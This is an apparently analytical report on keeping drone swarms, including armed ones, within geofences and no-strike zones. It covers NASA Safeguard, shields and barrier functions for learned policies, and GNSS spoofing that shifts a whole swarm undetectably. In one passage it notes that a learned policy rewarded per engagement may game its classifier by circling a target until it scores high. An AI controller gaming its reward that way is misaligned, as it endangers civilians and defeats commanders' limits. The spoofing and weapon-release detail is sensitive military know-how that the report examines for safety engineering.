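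Those tests used a landing instead of a fall. In *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) connected Safeguard to an explosive wire cutter on the motors' power cable. In two of their 48 flights, they let Safeguard cut the power. In the first, the drone, a Tarot X6, climbed unexpectedly when the operator switched to automatic flight, then began an emergency descent and drifted towards the boundary on an 8-knot wind. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the motors and the drone fell inside the boundary.

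The first drone landed about 6 m farther than a calculation without wind or air resistance predicted. The second, a DJI S1000 in a 6-knot wind, landed about 3 m farther than predicted. Safeguard allows for an unexpected push at the moment of termination, but the horizontal push the team had set for the first drone was only half of what would have reproduced its fall. The team concluded that wind needed its own buffer and chose 10 m, enough for a 15-knot wind at a height of 30 m and a speed of about 5 m/s. A drone flying at 25 m/s and a height of 100 m would need a different buffer, and two falls are very little evidence for calculating it.

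Safeguard also ends the flight if either of its two satellite-navigation sources fails or if they disagree too much. The rule is cautious for an unarmed drone over an empty field, but it would let a jammer bring a drone down.

### What later tests added

NASA later made Safeguard part of a larger system that also tracked the battery, the radio link, nearby buildings and people on the ground. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, report 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done and 54 in which it controlled the autopilot. They ranked its responses in advance: landing at once, then flying to an assigned landing point, then hovering. If one threat required landing and another required hovering, the system chose landing.

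The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the system reacted to them as intended. Ancel and colleagues say the tests verified the software but did not fully validate it. After each response a pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard, so the tests did not show whether the drone could have continued its mission safely without help.

The system also had no independent recovery controller. Its commands went through the commercial autopilot, and Ancel and colleagues write that a full version would need a highly assured controller for when the autopilot cannot control the aircraft. Cutting the motors, as Geuther and colleagues did, avoids relying on the autopilot but crashes the aircraft.

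Distances from these tests do not apply to a faster swarm. The building monitor checked the drone's position twice a second and raised an alert at 15 m. A drone flying at 25 m/s would cover 12.5 m of that between two checks.

Flights using Safeguard continued until October 2023. Young and colleagues had earlier listed size, ruggedness, wind and certification as unfinished work, and Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues (2019) patented the design for NASA as *Assured geo-containment system for unmanned aircraft*. Thales' commercial product *ScaleFlyt Geocaging* now does a similar job. It is a 37-gram add-on with its own satellite receiver, connected to a flight-termination system independent of the flight controller.

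### ICAROUS

ICAROUS, also from NASA Langley, is onboard software that can reroute a drone in flight. Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues introduced it in *ICAROUS* as part of NASA's work on managing low-altitude drone traffic. It sends avoidance commands to the autopilot when the drone is about to cross a geofence, hit an obstacle or come too close to another aircraft. It can then guide the drone back to its route.

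In *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture*, Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues describe the architecture as a set of formally verified algorithms for planning paths, avoiding traffic, handling geofences and making decisions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that an algorithm meets its specification. NASA has flight-tested the software and released its source code.

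ICAROUS cannot replace Safeguard because it needs an autopilot that still responds to commands, so it would not have stopped a drone in the Fire Scout's condition. The two can work together, and Young and colleagues suggest connecting Safeguard's warning signal to ICAROUS. The drone would then first try to fly around the zone, and Safeguard would end the flight only if that failed.

### Warning, refusing, rerouting and ending the flight

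Geofences therefore differ in what happens at the boundary as well as in where the boundary is.

| Method | What happens | What it depends on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A pilot or autopilot receives an alert | Someone or something that reacts in time | The drone may carry on |
| Refusal | The software rejects a take-off, waypoint or command | A working autopilot and a current map | Wind or a fault can still carry the drone across |
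| Rerouting | The drone flies around the zone | A working autopilot and clear airspace | Uses time and battery |
| Termination | The drone lands or falls | An independent unit and a trustworthy position | Loses the drone and endangers people below |

The best-known civilian geofencing system used to block flights in restricted zones but now largely warns operators instead. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, introduced the system in 2013. From 13 January 2025, it replaced its own US zones with official FAA data. DJI (2025) announced that its former Restricted Zones would appear as Enhanced Warning Zones, after a similar change in the European Union in 2024. Operators now get an alert but face no automatic restriction (DroneDJ, *No more automatic No-Fly Zones*, 2025).

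DJI defends the change by saying that the system was always educational and never an enforcement tool. That claim is hard to reconcile with software that had stopped drones from flying. DJI's better argument is that the law makes the operator responsible, so the operator should have control. A lock in a consumer drone can also block a lawful flight, such as a police search near an airport.

The argument assumes an operator who sees the alert, understands it and can still steer. If a swarm has lost contact with its commander, a warning helps only if it goes to software on board. Refusing commands is also not enough, even for a swarm with a perfect map, because it cannot stop a drone that no longer follows commands. An adequate design for the invented mission would use all four methods in turn, ending with termination.

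### What changes when the drone is armed

Debris is the nearest civilian equivalent of a weapon's reach, although a weapon is designed to travel beyond the aircraft. Young and colleagues list nine criteria for a reliable geofence, including that designers consider high-energy parts that fly beyond the limit when an aircraft breaks up.

The monitor therefore needs a second output that can block the release of a weapon. Safeguard already predicts where a drone would land if it lost power. A similar calculation could predict where a munition would land if released now, and the monitor could block the release if that point were less than 550 m from the hospital. The default should again be not to attack. If the release mechanism works only while the monitor keeps sending permission, the weapon stays on the aircraft if the monitor fails.

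For a one-way attack drone, blocking the release means abandoning the attack, which becomes impossible shortly before impact. With the braking figures above, the drone has to begin stopping 75 m from the vehicle, three seconds before it would hit. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s can travel 30 m towards the hospital. The software would therefore have to require 580 m between the vehicle and the hospital, instead of 550 m, at the last point where the drone can still stop.

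Ending the flight also becomes more dangerous. Suppose a multirotor loses power while flying towards the hospital at 25 m/s and a height of 100 m, and its warhead explodes on the ground. If the fragments have a range of 40 m, the monitor would have to act 185 m before the 500 m zone, or 685 m from the hospital wall, to keep them out of the zone. A fuze that stays safe in a crash would reduce the danger, but designers would have to show that it works.

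A commander may allow drones to fly over a no-strike zone, such as one around a hospital. If an armed drone fails there, a unit that cuts its power will drop its warhead inside the protected zone. A planner can make the zone a keep-out geofence for drones that still carry a weapon and allow only unarmed ones to fly over it.

Neighbouring drones can also prevent a drone from recovering by occupying the airspace it needs, and Safeguard tracks boundaries but not other aircraft. If two fixed-wing drones fly side by side towards a fence and reverse course by turning towards each other, each uses 220 m of the space between them, so they must be at least 440 m apart, plus an allowance for position error. If both turn right, they keep their distance. A planner can set this rule before launch, and drones can follow it without radio, but it helps only drones flying in roughly the same direction.

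Drones that follow one another also need a gap. If the leader brakes and the drone behind reacts 0.5 s later, the gap shrinks by 12.5 m at 25 m/s. If each drone's position may also be wrong by 20 m, the gap has to be at least 52.5 m. This hardly matters during the search, when 24 drones are spread over 24 square kilometres, but it matters when several converge on one vehicle near the hospital.

Alternatively, drones could share their recovery manoeuvres, so that each checks its own against its neighbours'. Mehmood and colleagues' case studies suggest that this check can work for groups. In a real swarm, though, a drone that loses contact would be checking against manoeuvres its neighbours may since have changed. Coordinating safety systems is unfinished work even on a single aircraft. Ancel and colleagues list combining their system with one that avoids other aircraft as a subject for simulation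 and flight testing in 2024, because two independent safety systems may give conflicting commands.

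## Keeping learned swarm policies within limits

Runtime assurance lets engineers put an untrusted controller on an aircraft, and in a swarm that controller may be a trained neural network. Safeguard intervenes near the boundary and can end the flight, but a filter for a learned controller has to correct individual actions, perhaps many times a minute, and let the mission continue.

### Why engineers train swarm policies

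A policy is a rule that turns what a drone observes into its next action. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several drones learn together, and the best action for each depends on what the others do.

Engineers turn to learning because planning for all the drones together is too large a problem to solve in flight. Training does most of the calculation before launch, and each drone can then act on its own observations. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that a trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per drone whatever the size of the team, while a central calculation that corrected every drone's moves took 0.3 milliseconds for three drones and 16.9 for twenty.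 Learned policies can also do the task well. In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026), a team that learned to monitor an area without a central controller ended with less average uncertainty than a centrally controlled team.

### What a penalty teaches

The simplest way to teach a policy a limit is to subtract points whenever a drone breaks it. But the policy learns to maximise its average reward, which rare violations hardly change. If a shortcut past a keep-out zone earns 1 point and entering the zone loses 100, taking the shortcut raises the average reward as long as it leads into the zone less than 1% of the time. If each of 24 drones takes ten such shortcuts with a 0.5% risk, the swarm will enter the zone 1.2 times per mission on average.

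The drones also have to break the limit during training to learn the penalty. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two robots in a row of cells earn 10 points for reaching a goal and lose 1 for colliding. A policy can keep breaking the limit after it has become good at its task. In a test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained without a filter settled at a reasonable reward but kept breaking its limit until training ended.

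Penalties do help. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. It succeeded in 51.4% of 1,000 random tests without any safety measure and in 91.9% with a penalty. With random disturbances to its motion, success with the penalty fell to 87.6%. Engineers can also have the software raise the penalty until violations fall below a set budget. However, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, report that this kind of training is often unstable. The budget also limits only the average level of violations.

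### How a shield works

A shield is a filter that replaces any action of a learned policy that would break a formal specification. Researchers introduced it to reinforcement learning in 2018, for a single learner. A small invented example shows the steps:

1. A planner writes a specification, such as G ¬z, where z means that the drone is inside a keep-out zone.
2. Engineers build an abstract model, a coarse map of situations and moves that keeps only what matters for the limit. Here, 100 m cells are numbered by distance from the zone, with cell 0 inside it, and the drone heads either towards the zone or away. It can fly on, which takes it one cell further, or turn round, which also carries it one cell further before it heads away.
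3. Software computes the safe actions. It deletes cell 0, then every situation in which all actions lead to a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes. A drone in cell 1 heading for the zone ends up in cell 0 whatever it does, so the software deletes that situation. In cell 2, turning is the only safe action. In cell 3, both actions are safe.
4. The filter checks each action that the policy proposes. It lets safe actions through and replaces the others.

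The third step is the same calculation that Dong and colleagues use to generate behavior trees, but a shield lets the policy choose among the safe actions. Engineers can add wind to the model as an opponent, which is why researchers call the calculation a safety game. If a gust could push the drone one cell closer to the zone at any step, the drone has to turn 200 m earlier, in cell 4.

The model used to build a shield can be much coarser than the one needed to plan the mission. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build a shield for a search-and-rescue team, which would still have to learn the details of the terrain. Their shield corrects only unsafe actions and changes the actions of as few robots as possible.

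### Shields for several drones

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues were the first to build shields for several learners. Their central shield checks the whole team's joint action, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their factored version divides the space among several shields, and agents join or leave a shield as they move. Both versions kept small simulated teams safe during learning without making the learned policies worse.

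Drones that cannot communicate each need their own shield, which can block attacks that the rules allow. Suppose the swarm in the invented mission has made five of its six engagements, and two drones each see a target. Either drone may attack, but not both. If each shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other drone does, neither drone may attack, and the swarm loses an engagement that the commander allowed.

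*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with guarantees between the drones' shields. If the second drone's shield guarantees that the drone will hold its fire, the first drone's shield can permit the attack. Software checks each set of guarantees as a whole before training, and learning then picks the set that earns the most reward. Assigning permissions before launch, as in the earlier table on keeping count, is a simple case of the same idea.

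In three of Adalat and colleagues' six simulated tasks, separate shields without promises could not enforce the limit. In one of these, two robots stand on plates to hold doors open while a third goes through, and the third must always have a way back. Its shield can let it enter a doorway only with promises, because without them the shield has to allow for the others walking off. In the largest tasks, the search examined up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390.

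The proof covers every joint action the shields allow. It assumes that the abstract model is exact for the limit in question and that each robot can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes. The performance evidence comes only from simulation. In the tasks that allowed a comparison, teams with promises earned nearly as much reward as teams with a central controller.

### Control barrier functions

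A control barrier function does for continuous motion what a shield does for a grid. Engineers choose a function h of the drone's state x that is zero or more while the drone keeps the limit. For the 500 m keep-out geofence, h = d(p) − 500, the distance left to the fence. The filter then permits only controls that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The drone's maximum closing speed is proportional to its distance from the fence. With α = 0.2 per second, it may close at up to 25 m/s when it is 125 m from the fence, at up to 10 m/s when 50 m away, and not at all at the fence. A drone that starts with h ≥ 0 and always obeys the inequality therefore never crosses the fence.

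If the policy commands a higher speed than this, the filter picks the nearest permitted velocity. A drone 50 m away that is commanded to fly straight at the fence at 25 m/s slows to 10 m/s, while one flying along the fence is unaffected. Braking along this curve peaks at 5 m/s², the rate in the earlier example. But the drone begins to slow 125 m out, twice the distance it needs for a full stop at that rate, so the smoother approach leaves less airspace for full-speed flight toward the fence.

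The inequality protects the drone only if the drone always has an available control that satisfies it. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so h has to include its heading and turn radius as well as distance. A variant that Waqas and colleagues use also covers a drone that starts outside its permitted region, for example because a new zone has appeared around it. This variant brings the drone back within a calculable time if the aircraft can fly the required manoeuvre.

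To prevent collisions, every pair of drones needs its own barrier, so 24 drones need 276. Graph-based barriers reduce the computation by using a neural network that takes in only the neighbours within sensing range. *GCBF+* (2024) describes one that flew eight small quadrotors past each other and, according to the paper, works for any number of drones without retraining. Two limitations matter for missions with geofences. Learned barriers lack deterministic guarantees, as Choi and colleagues point out, and GCBF+ is known to deadlock around obstacles, which is why *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) left them out of its scaling tests.

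*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) models very large swarms as a density, like a gas, and puts barriers on that density. This suits a limit on crowding much better than a cap of two engagements per square kilometre, because a density doesn't include a count of individual strikes.

### Does a policy learn to lean on its filter?

If a filter corrects every dangerous action during training, the policy is never trained on the consequences. A dangerous proposal and a safe one can lead to the same safe action and the same reward, so the learning software may rate them equally. Gadipudi and colleagues tested what happens when the filter is removed after training. The table gives their results from 300 attempts per method, in which three simulated drones with momentum had to cross paths among four obstacles.

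| How the policy was trained | Attempts with a collision | Drones that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a filter, with no other safety measure | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Behind a filter, with a penalty for unsafe proposals (Yang and colleagues' method) | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Behind a filter, learning only from the corrected actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| The same, plus copying the filter in artificial near-collisions | 0.0% | 93.4% |

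Gadipudi and colleagues developed the last method and also ran the rival method, which others had designed for a single robot. The rival method did badly because every route through the crowd came close to something, so the penalty discouraged the drones from moving towards their goals. The new method loses little performance, since the filter itself got only 95% of drones to their goals.

Yang and colleagues found the same dependence with one robot. After training with a filter, it succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, which is worse than the 51.4% for a robot trained without any safety measure. When they added a penalty for proposed actions that the filter had to correct, the robot succeeded in 92.7% of tests without the filter and 99.0% with it.

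These results show that a policy can come to depend on its filter, but not that it steers toward the boundary, because a policy that simply ignores the limit would also crash without the filter. Counting the filter's corrections would be a better test. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a controller unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. However, it also claims to prove that training behind a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained and deployed with the same filter learned tactics that avoided unnecessary corrections.

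A learned policy's dependence on the filter matters most to a mission planner when the filter can fail. A central filter needs a link to every drone, and jamming may cut that link. A policy that relies on constant correction also keeps the drone close to its limit, where a 20 m position error is enough to exceed it. Planning staff could therefore ask how often the filter intervened in tests and how the policy behaves in simulation without it.

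Deliberately removing the filter replaces a proof about every action with weaker evidence. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a drone can cross its safety margin, which depends on the error in copying the filter. The proof covers drones whose velocity the policy sets directly. To bound the chance of a collision, it also assumes that the artificial near-collisions cover the situations the drones meet in flight. For drones with momentum, the error term could use up most of the margin, so the evidence for them comes from counted results instead of a proof.

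In that count, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 attempts. The attempts covered six settings with one or three drones, 300 attempts per setting, so the true collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 1%. Larger teams collided more often. When Gadipudi and colleagues ran the three-drone policy from the table on 16 drones in a crowded crossing, 7.0% of attempts had a collision. In 17 of 18 indoor flights with three or five real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact. Cameras supplied the drones' positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policy.

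### Where the guarantee fails

A shield can be proven correct for its model and still let a drone break the limit if the model is wrong. In the grid example, a drone whose shield leaves out gusts waits until cell 2 to turn, and a gust then carries it into the zone. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields typically require known dynamics, which engineers seldom have. Its method estimates a range of possible behaviour from samples and guards against the worst case in that range. The guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

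Shields for separate drones also depend on how neighbouring drones behave. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 25 m/s, and each shield is designed for both to brake at 5 m/s². They must start braking at least 125 m apart. If one has failed and doesn't brake, they collide about three seconds after the other starts braking from that distance, even though its shield worked correctly. In the door example, a robot that breaks down and leaves its plate can trap the one beyond the door.

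Drones can check on each other instead of relying on commitments fixed in advance, but this takes time and a radio link. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 outdoor flights, including six with eight drones, in which each drone checked whether it would be safe for the next four seconds. A check took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting where the drone might go. Two drones flying toward each other at 25 m/s each close 25 m in that half second.

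Two shields may each leave a drone a safe action but leave none when combined. For example, a drone can avoid a neighbour on its left by turning right, or a fence on its right by turning left, but it can't do both at once. Choi and colleagues call this a "leaky corner" and say that finding all such corners without redoing the whole calculation is an open problem. They train the policy to avoid places where several conflicts could arise at once, and they have the filter handle the most urgent pair first. This makes leaky corners rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

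Designers choose what a filter does when no action satisfies every constraint, and a commander may never hear about that choice. For drones with momentum, Gadipudi and colleagues' training filter is allowed to break a constraint and incur a penalty if no permitted acceleration exists. This makes the hard limit a soft one in the most difficult cases, which may suit limits on flight but not limits on force.

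None of these methods checks whether the classifier has identified a target correctly. A shield can block an attack when the aim point is too close to the hospital, but if the classifier labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the attack satisfies the specification. Learning could make this worse, because a policy rewarded for each engagement may learn to circle a vehicle until some angle produces a high enough score. Repeated looks increase the chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier classifier example.

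## Geofences when satellite navigation is jammed or spoofed

Every geofence monitor, shield and barrier function compares an estimate of the drone's position with a map, and cannot detect from this comparison that the estimate is wrong. Most drones get the estimate from satellite navigation, in which a receiver times signals from satellites about 20,000 km away. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them.

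### No position and a wrong position

Jamming leaves the receiver with no position or a visibly poor one, so software can detect the problem and refuse to attack. Spoofing is harder to deal with because the receiver still calculates a position that looks precise. Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology makes this point in remarks relayed by ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*. He explains that the aircraft flies an unintended course while responding correctly to the position its receiver calculates.

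Suppose false signals put a drone's calculated position 600 m south of its true one, and the drone finds a vehicle 20 m south of the hospital wall. Its software works out the vehicle's coordinates from the drone's own position, so it calculates a distance of 620 m to the wall. Because the limit is 550 m, the monitor permits the attack with a robustness margin of +70 m, when the true margin is −530 m. The flight log contains the same false positions, so an analyst who replays it will find no violation.

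The boundary of the search area shifts too, so the drone can fly 600 m beyond the northern edge before the monitor reacts, while the monitor turns it back 600 m before the southern edge. A second receiver does not help if it picks up the same false signals, so Safeguard's comparison of its two satellite-navigation sources could miss the error.

In 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated the effect by sending false GPS signals to a small uncrewed helicopter at a US test range. The signals indicated that the helicopter was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend until a safety pilot took over.

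### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported to the International Civil Aviation Organization that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems). In April the interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and over 40% in some areas. Traficom, the Finnish communications agency, recorded a further increase in spring 2026. Its *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) describes round-the-clock interference with aviation in southern and central Finland.

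These figures come mostly from aircraft that fly high enough to receive signals from distant transmitters. Hills and buildings may block those signals for a drone flying at 100 m. However, Air Freight News' *Helsinki pilot confirms gaps in drone navigation safety* (2026) describes a pilot study in Helsinki that confirmed concerns about interference at low altitude, after drone operators had reported sudden, total loss of position. Military drones may also fly much closer to a jammer than airliners do. Müürsepp describes a network of small Russian jammers, each with a range of about 25 km, that protect strategic sites. One such jammer anywhere in the example search area would cover all of it, and a drone above the jammer would need almost 17 minutes to fly out of range.

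Most of the evidence from the Middle East comes from ships. In March 2026, interference disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reports more than 1,650 on 7 March, but Windward sells ship-tracking data, and its count includes interference with the positions that ships broadcast.

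Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes false positions that showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. A navigator can reject such positions at a glance, and so could software with a map of the coast. That check would not catch a false position 600 m from the true one if there were similar fields at both places.

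### Armed drones that crossed borders

Finnish police and border guards investigated four Ukrainian drones, all carrying explosives, that came down in Finland in March and April 2026. They concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with wind, had thrown the drones off course, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Jamming and wind were enough to send the drones into the wrong country without spoofed positions.

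Estonian investigators could not establish why a drone crashed in a field in August 2025. Wreckage, explosive residue and residents' recordings of the flight indicated that the drone was of Ukrainian origin, but investigators could not determine whose actions had brought it to Estonia. Prosecutors closed the case that December because further evidence would have required help from Russia, ComplexDiscovery reports.

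In March 2026 drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Officials and analysts named Russian interference as a likely cause, but Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) found it unclear whether Russia was deliberately redirecting drones. Latvian forces shot down a drone in August, and the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) attributes its course "most likely" to Russian electronic warfare.

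Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones that entered the country in 2026, six of which crashed there, compared with thousands that had attacked Russian targets nearby, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). If at least 2,000 drones took part in those attacks, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. More may have entered undetected, because Estonian radars detect aircraft below 100 m only intermittently. Herem also listed wrong settings and damage from Russian air defences as possible causes, so the count doesn't measure the effect of jamming alone.

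It also does not measure how often geofences fail. These drones flew long one-way routes, some to targets up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, whereas the example swarm stays within a few kilometres of a hospital. The cases still show that armed drones can stray far from their routes, and a border geofence that used the same wrong position would not have stopped them.

### How fast a position drifts

A drone without satellite signals can still estimate its position by dead reckoning. It starts from its last known position and adds up its own measurements of speed and direction. The errors add up too. If they come to 1% of the distance flown and nothing corrects them, the drone in the example mission ends its search with:

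distance flown = 25 m/s × 2,700 s = 67.5 km

position error = 1% × 67.5 km = 675 m

The position error exceeds the 500 m radius around the hospital after 50 km, or about 33 minutes. By the end of the search, the drone could be directly over the building while its software calculates that it is outside the zone.

The 675 m figure assumes the errors all push the same way. An unmeasured wind of 0.25 m/s would have that effect, because it moves the drone in the same direction whichever way it flies. A compass with a small constant error does less harm in a search made of parallel passes, because the eastbound and westbound errors cancel. If each 6 km pass added an independent error of 60 m in a random direction, the total after 11 passes would typically be about 200 m. Relying on that lower figure means assuming the drone can measure the wind almost perfectly.

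### Other ways to find a position

Whether a remedy limits drift depends on whether it supplies an absolute position, one tied to the map, or only measures movement.

| Source of position | Removes accumulated drift? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | No | Small errors grow very quickly |
| Camera that tracks the ground passing below | No | Error grows with distance flown |
| Camera images matched with stored images | Yes | Changed or featureless ground |
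| Ground height matched with a terrain map | Yes | Flat ground |
| Distances to other drones | Only if some of them have an absolute position | Errors that the drones share |
| Authenticated satellite signals | Yes | Jamming |

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and radio interference does not affect them. But an uncorrected acceleration error b produces a position error of about ½bt² after t seconds. For example, an error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. On their own, sensors of that quality can replace satellite navigation only briefly. To keep its position error to 1% of the distance flown, a drone usually needs something else to measure its speed, such as a camera.

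Matching camera images with stored satellite images can remove the drift completely. At a height of 100 m, a one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts the calculated position by less than 2 m. Wrong matches are much more dangerous. Snow, darkness, destroyed buildings or rows of similar fields can lead the software to match the wrong place and, as with spoofing, produce a false position that looks precise.

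Terrain matching compares measured ground heights with a stored map. A 2 m error in measured height shifts the estimated position by 10 m on a slope that rises 20 m in every 100 m, and by 100 m on a slope that rises 2 m in every 100 m. On flat ground the method gives no position.

Authentication adds a digital signature to satellite messages so that receivers can reject forged ones. The EU's Galileo system has offered this to civilian users since 2025. Signatures don't help when jamming blocks the signal, and they protect a message's content but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. Adoption is also slow. Todd Humphreys of the Texas laboratory says that many ships, and the built-in receivers of all aircraft flying today, use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is unsigned.

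### When the whole swarm is wrong in the same direction

Drones in a swarm can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with their calculated positions. This exposes a single drone with a false position, because its distances do not fit. It cannot expose an error that all the drones share. If false signals shift every position by the same vector s, then for any two drones at p₁ and p₂:

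distance = |(p₁ + s) − (p₂ + s)| = |p₁ − p₂|

If spoofing shifts every drone's measured position by the same amount, the shift cancels out when the drones compare positions. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot in defences that rely on the drones' relative positions. Averaging doesn't remove the shift either. If 24 drones have independent errors of 20 m, the average of their errors is typically about 4 m, but a shared shift of 600 m remains 600 m.

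When spoofing shifts every drone's position estimate by the same amount, the drones still avoid one another, count engagements correctly and keep their strikes the required distance apart, because those rules depend on counts and relative positions. Only the limits tied to the map fail, such as the search area and the hospital zone. A commander who spot-checks the formation and the engagement count could therefore be wrongly reassured while the whole swarm is in the wrong place.

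*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* proposes giving some trusted drones, called anchors, an absolute reference independent of satellites, so that the other drones can work out their positions from the anchors. In a simulation with eight drones running real autopilot software, this reduced a satellite-navigation error of about 10.1 m to 0.39 m for the non-anchor drones. In another simulation, with computer-generated camera images, the median error was 7.1 cm when the drift was 3.2 m.

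These results are precise, but errors of 10 m and 3.2 m are small beside 675 m, and a simulation is an easier test than smoke or snow over a real battlefield. The smallest false shift the method can detect also grows with the anchors' own drift. An anchor whose reference may be wrong by 50 m cannot reliably reveal a false shift of 30 m.

*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for signs that the signal comes from a nearby transmitter. Two drones 6 km apart see a satellite in the same direction to within about 0.02 degrees, but their directions to a ground transmitter 10 km away can differ by more than 30 degrees. The difference shrinks as drones fly closer together, so the method should suit a spread-out search better than a tight formation. Detecting a false signal doesn't give the swarm its true position, so the swarm is left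 in the same situation as if it were jammed. This is an improvement only if its software has a safe response to jamming.

### Limits that tighten as uncertainty grows

One response is to widen every margin as the position becomes less certain. If u is the largest error the position may have, the no-strike rule changes from d(a) ≥ 550 to:

d(a) ≥ 550 + u

For the example drone, u might start at 20 m and grow by 1% of the distance flown since the last reliable position, or 15 m per minute. The table assumes a small hospital in the centre of the search area and also applies u at the area's outer edges.

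| Time without correction | u | Required distance from the hospital | Area in which the drone may attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 m | 570 m | 22.6 km² |
| 15 minutes | 245 m | 795 m | 17.4 km² |
| 30 minutes | 470 m | 1,020 m | 12.2 km² |
| 45 minutes | 695 m | 1,245 m | 7.2 km² |

The swarm thus loses two-thirds of its attack area but stays within its limits, provided that u is the largest possible error. If a manufacturer's 1% is only a typical error, the margin is too small. If 675 m is one standard deviation of the error towards the hospital, and errors are normally distributed, the error in that direction would exceed 675 m about 16% of the time. A margin of three standard deviations, or 2,025 m, would cut this to about 0.1%, but the area is only 4 km wide, so no point in it would be far enough from both long edges.

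Growing margins work against jamming because the software can measure how long it has been without a signal. They don't help against undetected spoofing, because the receiver still reports an error of a few metres and the margin stays small. The software therefore needs an independent position estimate, such as one from a camera. Suppose the camera-based position may be wrong by up to 100 m and the satellite receiver reports an error of up to 3 m. If the two positions differ by more than 103 m, at least one error is larger than assumed and the software should block attacks. If they differ by less, the satellite position may still be wrong by up to 203 m, so it is safer to apply the limits on force to the camera-based position with its own margin of 100 m.

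A planner can also limit how old the last position fix may be. If the software permits an attack only within 60 seconds of a reliable image match, the position estimate drifts by at most 15 m, and the required distance in the example stays below 590 m. Over ground where the images don't match, the swarm could not attack.

### Holding, landing or going on

When a position is in doubt, the software should block attacks, as it does when no permitted plan exists. Where the aircraft should go depends on how fast its position error grows.

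A drone that is holding stays in place only if it can measure its movement over the ground. A fixed-wing drone circling at constant airspeed in a 5 m/s wind drifts 3 km in ten minutes, far enough to carry it from the centre of the example area across a boundary. A multirotor with a downward-facing camera can hover over one spot.

A drone that is going to land should do so early, because its position becomes less certain with every minute. If the planned landing site has a radius of 200 m and is two and a half minutes' flight away, the drone has to leave for it within about nine and a half minutes of losing its satellite signals to be sure of landing inside it. For one-way attack drones that cannot land safely, the planner has to choose an area where they may crash.

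When a drone loses reliable satellite navigation, continuing makes sense if it still has a way to correct its position, or if it can leave the jammed area without passing near protected places. Otherwise it should fly away from those places while it still knows roughly where they are.

Jamming is a main reason for letting drones attack without an operator's approval, so a commander could object that a swarm which stops attacking when jammed is useless where it is most wanted. Without satellite navigation, a drone can still hit a tank that its camera sees, but to check whether the tank is beside a hospital, it needs a position on a map or a camera that reliably recognises the surroundings. If it has neither, the commander can accept the lost attacks or keep the swarm out of areas that contain protected sites.

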